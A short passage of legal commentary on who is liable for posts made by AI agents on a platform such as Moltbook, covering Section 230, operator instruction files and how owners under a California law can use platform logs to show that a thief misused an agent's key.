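The platform's own liability in the United States is less certain. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others post. It doesn't protect them for content they helped to create, and an operator whose instruction file tells agents what to write about has arguably helped to create their posts. General suggestions such as Moltbook's probably don't remove the protection, but an instruction to recommend a particular investment might.

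Under the California law, owners can still defend themselves by showing that someone else caused the harm, such as a thief who used the agent's key. The best evidence for this is in the platform's log, so an operator that makes owners solely responsible should at least let them see the times, network addresses and actions recorded for their own agents.
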